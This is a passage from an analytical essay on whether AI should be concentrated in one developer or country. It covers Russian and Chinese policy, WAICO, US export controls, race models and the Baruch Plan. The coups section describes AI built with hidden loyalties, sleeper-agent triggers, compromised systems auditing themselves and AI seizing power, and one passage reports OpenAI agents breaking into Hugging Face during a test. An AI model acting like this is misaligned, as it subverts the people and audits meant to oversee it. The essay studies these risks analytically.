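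On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI conference in Moscow, Putin took back much of his most famous sentence about AI. He said the situation had changed dramatically since then. "Simply possessing even the latest generation of artificial intelligence no longer guarantees technological superiority," he said, as translated in Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). A leading country, he added, would also have to reorganise its economy and public services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together.

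Horowitz and Ding reached similar conclusions from the history of earlier technologies, so Putin may well be right. The view also suits a country with little prospect of building the best models. US sanctions have stopped Russia from importing the American chips it needs, and its supercomputers run on older ones, as AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports. SITA's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* puts Russia's data-centre capacity at about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. If each country's chance of winning matched its share of the three countries' combined capacity, which is a very crude assumption, the United States would have a 61 per cent chance, China 37 and Russia 2. Without any risk of disaster, racing would then be worth 61 points to the United States, barely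 more than sharing, and 2 points to Russia.

At the same conference Putin said that Russia must never again be in a position where "someone presses a button and everything stops working". He was referring to foreign companies that had abandoned their Russian customers, as many did after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He also worried that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users. Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России* quotes him as hoping that Russia can use AI to prove the advantages of its own values, so he does not want the technology to be neutral.

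In practice, Russia has partly exchanged one foreign supplier for another. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May to ask for its most advanced chips, but a person who knew about the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports that Russian companies heavily use Chinese open-weight models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, on their own servers. Nobody in China can switch off those copies. But Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so these models don't solve the problem of foreign values. Russia will also get future versions only if Chinese companies keep releasing them.

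### China's case and its new organisation

China makes the broadest official case against monopoly. In October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. Under its principles, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or political system. The initiative also opposes "technological monopolies" and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

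Premier Li Qiang repeated the argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent among the obstacles to its development. A government in Africa might agree with him, but the chip controls that concerned Li were aimed mainly at China, so his speech argued both for equal rights and for selling China better chips.

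On the same day, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a response to demands from the Global South to narrow the digital divide. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

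By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first to approve the agreement, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but the Russian government's decree took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

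Klerk.ru lists WAICO's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. None of these would require China to give a member its best model or a supply of chips. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If the other 37 members shared all the places equally, each could send about 27 people a year. That could make a real difference to a small country with few AI specialists, but it would do little to change who controls the most capable models.

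UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai for the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that every nation "needs a seat at the table". WAICO offers countries a seat, but it is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although Klerk.ru describes it as relying on the UN as its central platform. The Chinese government is the depositary, so it keeps the official treaty documents. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29 signatories.

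Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be one country's solo enterprise, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Within WAICO, though, China is far ahead of the other members in chips, models and money. Such an organisation could make its members much less dependent on the United States but more dependent on China. This would be an improvement for a government under US sanctions, such as Iran's. For Brazil or Indonesia, which can buy from both sides, the benefit depends on whether WAICO adds a second supplier or slowly crowds out the first.

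### France, India and other states that cannot win

Most governments have no realistic chance of a monopoly. Without sharing, another state would win, and it matters a great deal to them which one. Suppose a French or Japanese government values an American monopoly at 90 points, because it expects cheap access and continued protection, and a Chinese monopoly at 0. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster, the race is worth 63 points to this ally, slightly more than shared access. If the ally comes to trust Washington a little less and values an American monopoly at 80, the race is worth only 56 points, less than shared access, and the ally would switch from supporting the American lead to advocating sharing.

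France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for wider access to AI and "avoiding market concentration". The United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement treats monopoly mainly as an economic problem, and France's response was to build more AI in France. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment around the summit, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. The French government has also promoted Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models. The government wants the frontier to include a European company, which is a different aim from giving every country equal access.

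India puts more weight on access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit that AI governance had to include access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He also called for open-source systems. India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's final declaration refers to a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, under which countries would widen access to the basic resources for building it. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, which was easy to do because it did not oblige either of them to provide chips or models.

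During the New Delhi summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Microsoft and Google have each promised to invest at least $15 billion in India, mostly in data centres. India is therefore relying on American companies for much of its computing power while it pays Indian developers to train models in Indian languages. This strategy fits its speeches if India is mainly complaining about its economic share and its say in the rules, but it would be risky if the government seriously feared an American monopoly.

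In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. Such middle powers could pool their money and chips. They would still depend on some American and Taiwanese suppliers, but they would have more to bargain with, particularly since ASML is in the Netherlands.

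Kazakhstan has avoided choosing one AI supplier by dealing with several. It signed the WAICO agreement in July. In October President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev received the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and the Kazakh group Freedom Holding announced a large order for Nvidia's B300 chips. In November Tokayev went to Moscow and told Putin that Sberbank and the Russian technology company Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan. A country with three suppliers is less exposed to a decision by any one of them. But the first part of Freedom Holding's planned $2 billion computing centre, which it calls a "Sovereign AI Hub", will run on American chips that Washington could stop selling. AsiaOne points out that many Russian companies take advantage of Central Asian countries' good relations with the West, which might give Washington a reason to stop the sales.

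### Losing access to Fable 5

The US government can quickly cut off foreign users of American AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its national security powers over exports to bar Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models late on Friday 12 June.

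Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, Americans included, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown. It did so to be sure of complying with a rule based on nationality, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). An online service may know a customer's billing address and employer but not the nationality of every user. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

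The June order is the best evidence so far for the argument about dependence. Russia lost its Western suppliers after it invaded a neighbour, but the order made no exception for allies, so Canadian and Japanese customers lost access even though they had done nothing wrong. Companies that had built one of the two models into their products had no time to prepare. An allied government that had valued an American monopoly at 90 points might reasonably have chosen a lower number after the order.

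The order covered only two models from one company, so foreign customers could still turn to other American models, even if those were less capable. Governments with legitimate fears about a model's misuse also need a way to restrict it quickly, and China might do the same if it had the leading models. For a foreign government, however, the reason for a cut-off matters less than having no part in the decision. An open-weight model would have kept working, which is a strong argument for keeping one ready even if it is several months behind.

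### Washington's reply

The American government argues that other countries can have the benefits of AI without building the systems themselves. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting everything from chips and models to applications and technical standards to any country willing to join an American alliance. It warned that other countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet the demand. That same month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of AI technology.

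Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to New Delhi, argued to governments seeking sovereignty that a country becomes sovereign by owning and using the best technology available, and that it should not delay adopting AI while it tries to build everything alone. This is often good advice for a poor country. A clinic that needs help reading X-rays this year can't use a national model that might be ready in five years. If Ding is right that most of the economic benefit goes to countries that use a technology widely, a country that buys AI could do very well without owning a frontier developer.

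Exports do less for a government worried about dependence or security. The Commerce Department, which had the job of promoting American AI abroad, also issued the June order. Buyers may be able to run their chips for years, but they will keep needing new models, and the most capable ones usually stay on the developer's servers. The seller can also change its terms once customers have rebuilt their businesses around its products.

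Satellite navigation is a precedent for governments refusing to rely on one supplier for something their armed forces need. The United States has long let the whole world use GPS for free, but China, India and the European Union still spent many billions building their own systems. One reason was that Washington could deny them the signal in a crisis, and until 2000 the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A frontier AI developer costs more than a set of satellites and becomes obsolete sooner, so fewer countries could afford to protect themselves in the same way.

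### Whether they would refuse a monopoly of their own

Putin's 2017 promise to share AI as Russia shares nuclear technology was unusual because it covered what Russia would do if it won. But Russia shares nuclear technology by selling reactors through the state company Rosatom, often with Russian loans and long contracts for fuel and maintenance. Under such deals, Turkey and Egypt get electricity once their reactors are finished, and Russia gets customers who would find it difficult to switch suppliers. Russia has never shared its nuclear weapons on those terms. If Russia led in AI and kept Putin's promise exactly, it could end up in much the same position as the United States, which he complains about.

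Russia has shared some AI since then. Mitchell's *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (2026) reports that Sberbank (Sber) released its flagship model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, as open source in July 2026. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes a 432-billion-parameter model, its base version and intermediate copies from its training, which is more than many Western developers publish. An earlier release let companies adapt Sber's models and run them on private machines, and Open Source For You's *Sber Open Sources Russia's Most Advanced AI Models Under MIT Licence* describes that release as a way to strengthen national sovereignty.

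These releases help anyone who wants a good model in Russian, but they are weak evidence about what Russia would do with a lead. A developer that publishes a model behind the frontier gives up no advantage over the leader, and it gains users and free improvements, so a purely selfish company in Sber's position might well do the same.

China's releases are harder to dismiss, because its best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier and American companies use them. Chinese developers have given away work they could have sold, though partly for commercial reasons. A company with too few chips to serve the whole world can still win users by letting them run its model on their own chips. The companies also largely decide for themselves whether to release their models, and they can change their minds, as Alibaba seems to be starting to do. Whatever the motive, the releases reduce the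 danger of an American monopoly, but they don't commit China to releasing a model that is clearly ahead of everyone else's.

The Chinese government has never given up on leading in AI. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country can lead without monopolising, so this goal does not contradict Xi's speeches. China's conduct where it already has a near-monopoly is more troubling. It processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for several of them, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production for lack of parts. Although the United States had started that dispute, a foreign government could reasonably expect China to use control of the best AI in the same way.

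The Soviet Union made a similar argument against a monopoly in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb at the time and continued after the negotiations failed. It sincerely wanted the American monopoly to end, but it did not necessarily want a world without the bomb, and American officials could not tell whether it would have kept the treaty.

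Governments that oppose an AI monopoly today could give stronger evidence of their sincerity than the Soviet Union did. While they are still behind, they could agree to publish the weights of their best models within a fixed time, or to let foreigners inspect their largest data centres, and accept penalties for breaking the agreement later. A country gives up little by keeping such an agreement while it is behind, but would give up much more if it took the lead. India and France would risk almost nothing, since neither is likely to take the lead. China would risk a good deal, so a binding Chinese commitment would be much stronger evidence than further speeches in Shanghai.

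## Whether one developer would be safer than several

Governments that argue against an AI monopoly usually assume that several developers are safer than one. Some researchers think one would be safer, because a developer with no rivals has no reason to hurry. Which is safer depends partly on who the single developer would be.

A single developer could be a company, a state, an alliance or an international body. A company is the easiest to overrule, as long as its government remains stronger than the company. A democratic state answers to its own voters but not to foreigners. Several governments have a say in an alliance, but those with the chips and laboratories have much more than the rest. An international body could represent nearly everyone, but rival governments would first have to agree on who ran it.

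An argument for one of these monopolies may not support another. If the American developers merged, they would stop racing one another but would still be racing Chinese developers. The merger would also concentrate power within the United States.

A monopoly might also arise without anyone choosing it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which development is very expensive and serving each extra customer costs little. They estimate that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 2.5-fold each year. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, and many more groups have trained very expensive models since 2020 than in the two decades before. On balance, they expect fewer frontier developers in future.

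### The case for a single developer

A developer whose tests turn up something worrying can spend three months investigating if no rival is about to overtake it. If its closest rival is only a few weeks behind, it would lose the lead by waiting that long, and the new leader might be less careful. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart, while the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind. Merging the American companies would therefore give the merged company several months for testing.

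With a single developer, there would also be less to guard. If five separate developers each had a 10 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41 per cent. One developer with the same defences would run a 10 per cent risk, and it could spend the combined security budget of all five on one set of buildings. Davidson and his co-authors, who oppose centralisation in general, accept that it could reduce racing, pay for more safety work and make theft harder. But spies would then all concentrate on the same target, so the risk of theft would probably rise above 10 per cent.

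These benefits depend on the developer using its spare time and money for safety. NASA had no American rival in crewed spaceflight in January 1986, yet it launched the shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had warned that the cold might make the booster seals fail. Much of the pressure to launch came from NASA's own flight schedule. An AI monopolist might likewise set itself deadlines, or its president or shareholders might set them.

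### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a mathematical case for fewer developers. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

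Each team values its own working AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can beat a much better one by skipping precautions.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They first assume that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

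s = µ / (en)

with s equal to 1 whenever µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both make each team less careful.

If teams know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. Calling that margin Δ, the leader chooses

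s = Δ / e

again up to 1. The second team could overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and at this value of s the extra risk is no longer worth it.

With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Teams know their own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
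| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, five teams always run a higher risk than two with the same enmity and information. Outside it, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

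Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close will take risks to stay ahead. But teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

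Today's industry is closest to the case where every team knows the others' capabilities, since independent testers publish regular comparisons, although developers may have better unreleased models. In that case, a merger improves safety only if it widens the leader's margin. For example, if three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.3 and 0.7 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the top two merge and keep the higher capability, the margin grows and the safety level rises to 0.8, but if the bottom two merge, it stays at 0.2.

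In this model, a team with no competitors is perfectly safe because it gains nothing by skipping precautions. This result depends on the assumption that a team knows how dangerous its AI is and can remove the danger completely if it wants to, and neither is true of real developers. The only harm the model includes is accidents. At full enmity, the losers consider the winner's success as bad as a disaster, but the table counts it as a safe outcome, even though it is what people who fear a monopoly are worried about.

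### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed an international monopoly on atomic energy. In March 1946 an American committee whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended that a UN agency own or run every dangerous stage of the work, starting with the uranium mines. The advisers did not trust inspection alone, because if countries could run their own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. If only the agency could run such plants, finding a national one would be enough to prove that a country was cheating.

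President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added a provision that no Security Council member could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. It also expected the new agency to have a pro-American majority, as the UN did at the time.

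Gromyko's rival proposal to ban the bomb reversed the American plan's order, so that the United States would disarm first and effective controls would come later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a world monopoly was impossible without the Soviet Union. Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's position on the veto. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version, because he had already ordered a bomb and inspectors would have found the project.

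Governments that tried to create an international AI monopoly would also disagree about who should go first. The leader would have to hand over its models and the followers would have to stop trying to catch up, and each side would want proof that the other had done its part. The advisers' argument about ownership carries over, since inspectors could enforce a rule that only one body may train the largest models more easily than a rule about what each country's models are for. But ordinary businesses also use the chips that train frontier models, whereas enriched uranium has few uses. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a cheat would need.

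### Seizing power with obedient AI

A dictator needs soldiers to shoot and officials to carry out orders, and some may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI more capable than human experts could remove this check. By their estimate, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy needed about as much computing power as a human brain. A president or general could replace these people with systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside a developer could train systems with a secret loyalty, and a few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

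These dangers reinforce each other. In one scenario, a chief executive could replace most of the company's researchers with obedient AI and have it build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help design its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, and the army would eventually buy drones that run on one of them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that show a behaviour only when a trigger appears. A coup might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

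Having only one developer would make most of these steps easier. That developer would know far more than any outsider about how to hide a loyalty in an AI system and how to find one, and its audits would be worth little if compromised AI systems carried them out. With several developers, an army could buy systems from more than one and have them monitor each other. A developer with competitors also has to offer customers something close to its best model, while a monopolist can withhold it.

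However, more developers also means more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of having a leader who attempts one. If there is only one developer and nobody can stop it, the risk of a successful coup is 2 per cent. With five developers, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10 per cent, so the others would have to defeat four attempts in five to bring the risk back down to 2 per cent.

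Rival developers could audit the leader's systems only if their own were nearly as good. According to the Forethought report, there is a 40 per cent chance that software improvements in the first four months after AI research is fully automated will equal three years of progress at the recent rate. In that case, a rival four months behind would be auditing systems far more advanced than any it had built.

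Defenders of a central project can reply that it could have safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors suggest several, such as letting multiple companies sell access to its models, having the legislature approve senior appointments, and giving courts and allied governments a role in oversight. They admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, and they advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

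A coup could also lead to the loss of control over AI that a single developer was supposed to prevent. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who relied on AI to seize power would have few humans left to keep the AI in check. If the AI systems had goals of their own, they could then take power for themselves.

### Uncorrected errors and broken promises

Rivals also help people notice and repair a developer's mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later said his company had relied on a Chinese model in its response because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. If OpenAI had been the only developer, Hugging Face would have had to defend itself with whatever OpenAI was willing to supply. However,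 the lack of restrictions would also help an attacker, and the break-in happened despite plenty of competition among developers.

Independent auditors could do some of this work under a monopoly if they had enough access. The Forethought report describes an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model. Teams with access to the model's training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. But a developer with no rivals would have little to lose by turning auditors away, unless a government forced it to let them in.

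Any promise to share the benefits has the same weakness. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain and Canada places on a committee that supervised the wartime work on the atomic bomb, and Britain expected the cooperation to continue in peacetime. In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Britain could do little about it except build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

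A would-be monopolist could make its promises more credible by giving up some control in advance. For example, a state could deposit copies of its models with its allies, or leave a foreign company such as ASML in control of machines it needs. Such arrangements work only while those models or machines still matter. If the leader's AI learned to design better ones, the leader's partners would lose their leverage.

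### How developers have used the argument

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop Google from being the only serious developer of AGI. Google had bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Their emails became public in 2024, through Musk's legal action against the company and OpenAI's replies to him.

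OpenAI's founders soon had similar fears about each other. In September 2017, during talks about a new company structure, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and so did not want a structure that could give Musk absolute control of AGI. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. The argument against a monopoly was convenient for people who wanted to build AGI themselves, but Brockman and Sutskever also applied it to their most important backer.

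OpenAI's founders created a new competitor, although Armstrong and his co-authors had recommended encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's 2018 charter came closer to that advice. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project shared similar values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified. Distrust of whoever was ahead has helped to create several of today's leading developers, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and xAI, which Musk founded in 2023.

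In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually prefer to accept the same bargain.

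Several companies could compete inside such a coalition, so their systems could still check one another, but the companies would also still have reasons to rush. Its members would be far from equal as long as all its leading developers were American. The order that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 also applied to customers in allied democracies, the countries that Amodei wanted in the coalition.

Anthropic would benefit from the plan, because limits on chips weaken its Chinese competitors and the coalition's governments would be natural customers. It also gave up some income for the same cause in 2025, when it stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership. That makes it more likely that Amodei believes the argument, but it does not show that his company would give up a lead of its own.

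On 23 September 2026 both chief executives addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said the two main dangers were losing control of the future to AI and AI concentrating power in too few hands (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else". The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* reports a further warning, that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief to justify almost anything. OpenAI's founders had come close to that belief in 2015, when they thought it safer to build AGI themselves than to leave it to Google.

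Amodei's position was different. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* presents Altman and Amodei as jointly opposing domination by any one company or country, but quotes only Altman saying so. Amodei's closest remark, as Mint quotes it, was "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone." This remark is about managing risk, and someone who wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead could agree with it.

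Altman and Amodei gave up little by opposing a monopoly, since neither of their companies had one and each would suffer if a competitor won. Altman also asked for common testing standards that would not lock in incumbents, but OpenAI is an incumbent and could afford compulsory tests more easily than a new company could. Amodei told the council that Anthropic had the best record in the industry for preventing the risks he described, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). That claim could also help Anthropic win customers. Delangue said that the world needed open-source AI to defend itself, and his company's business depends on people sharing open models.

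The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, told the same meeting that the companies were racing by choice. If he is right, several developers could slow down under common rules without merging, which would weaken the main argument for having only one.

### Whether a government commands its companies

Altman's promise about companies and countries depends partly on the US government. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he said that OpenAI, as "an American company", would be governed by US law, although it recognised the sovereignty of the other democracies present, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Even if OpenAI wants to share its technology with the world, it might have to obey an order to keep it in the United States.

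The US government has shown that it can stop a company from supplying a model, but has found it harder to make one supply a model on the government's terms. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. The government could damage Anthropic's business but also depended on its product.

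Segal thinks the companies' knowledge gives them more power, because they understand their systems better than any regulator does and a breakthrough could surprise the government. They also have more money to spend on AI. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, a small fraction of private AI investment in the United States. A government can seize a data centre, but it would still need people who know how to run the models.

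China's government has a firmer hold on its companies. Segal describes its policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. A Chinese company with the world's best AI would probably find it very hard to refuse the state. For other countries, a monopoly held by a Chinese company might therefore be almost the same as one held by the Chinese state.

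In an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers the opposite possibility, a company too powerful for any state. The company would first have to become the only developer of frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour, but other people would still own the factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy.

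The company would therefore have to build its own physical capital before a competitor caught up. Davidson imagines that it acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If robots and factories could double that capital every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined. But he expects physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI arrives, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that AI which had already been through an intelligence explosion might build much faster, and that he now finds the scenario more plausible, though still unlikely.

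A company has one advantage over a country in this scenario. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of firms that want to export. But the new factories could also make weapons, which would give the government a strong reason to intervene. Unless the company already controlled the government, it would have to delay intervention with lobbying and lawsuits until the factories were finished.

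## How belief in a decisive prize produces a race

A government can start racing for AI just because it believes that coming second would be much worse than coming first, even without proof that the winner will dominate. Two governments that share this belief will behave much the same whether or not it is true.

### Speeding up or holding back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to go faster and put less effort into reducing risks. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, while the other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives a smaller payoff, B.

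If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from disasters such as a great-power war or an AI system that nobody can control.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 20 per cent and c is 10. The first number in each cell is Country 1's expected payoff.

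| Disaster cost of 10 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if Country 2 holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if Country 2 accelerates. The same is true of Country 2, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose they expect a disaster cost of 40.

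| Disaster cost of 40 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 should too, because 60 is better than 44. But if Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 should still accelerate, because 20 is better than −4. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the countries have to find their way to the better one. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

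(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game when c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. In both tables it is 0.3 × 80, or 24.

The prize in this test is the difference between first and second place, not the total value of AGI. AGI could make both countries much richer and still not be worth racing for if the loser could soon copy it. With B at 70, the left side falls to 9, and even a disaster cost of 10 makes mutual restraint stable. The evidence that followers are usually months behind therefore matters, as does what a leader could do in those months.

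A mistake by just one government can start a race. Suppose B is 70 and c is 10, but Country 2 believes that B is 20 and accelerates. Country 1 knows the true value, but it can expect 66 points if it holds back and 75 if it accelerates, so it joins a race it knows is pointless. Abraham and colleagues do not model this case because they assume that both governments see the same payoffs.

They also assume that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, which is why racing is always the better response to a racer in their game. If the second country added another 30 points to the disaster cost in the second table, a mutual race would be worth −10 to each. A country facing a racer would then do better to hold back and accept −4. Whether it makes sense for a country to match a racing rival therefore depends heavily on how much its own project adds to the risk.

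### When trust helps

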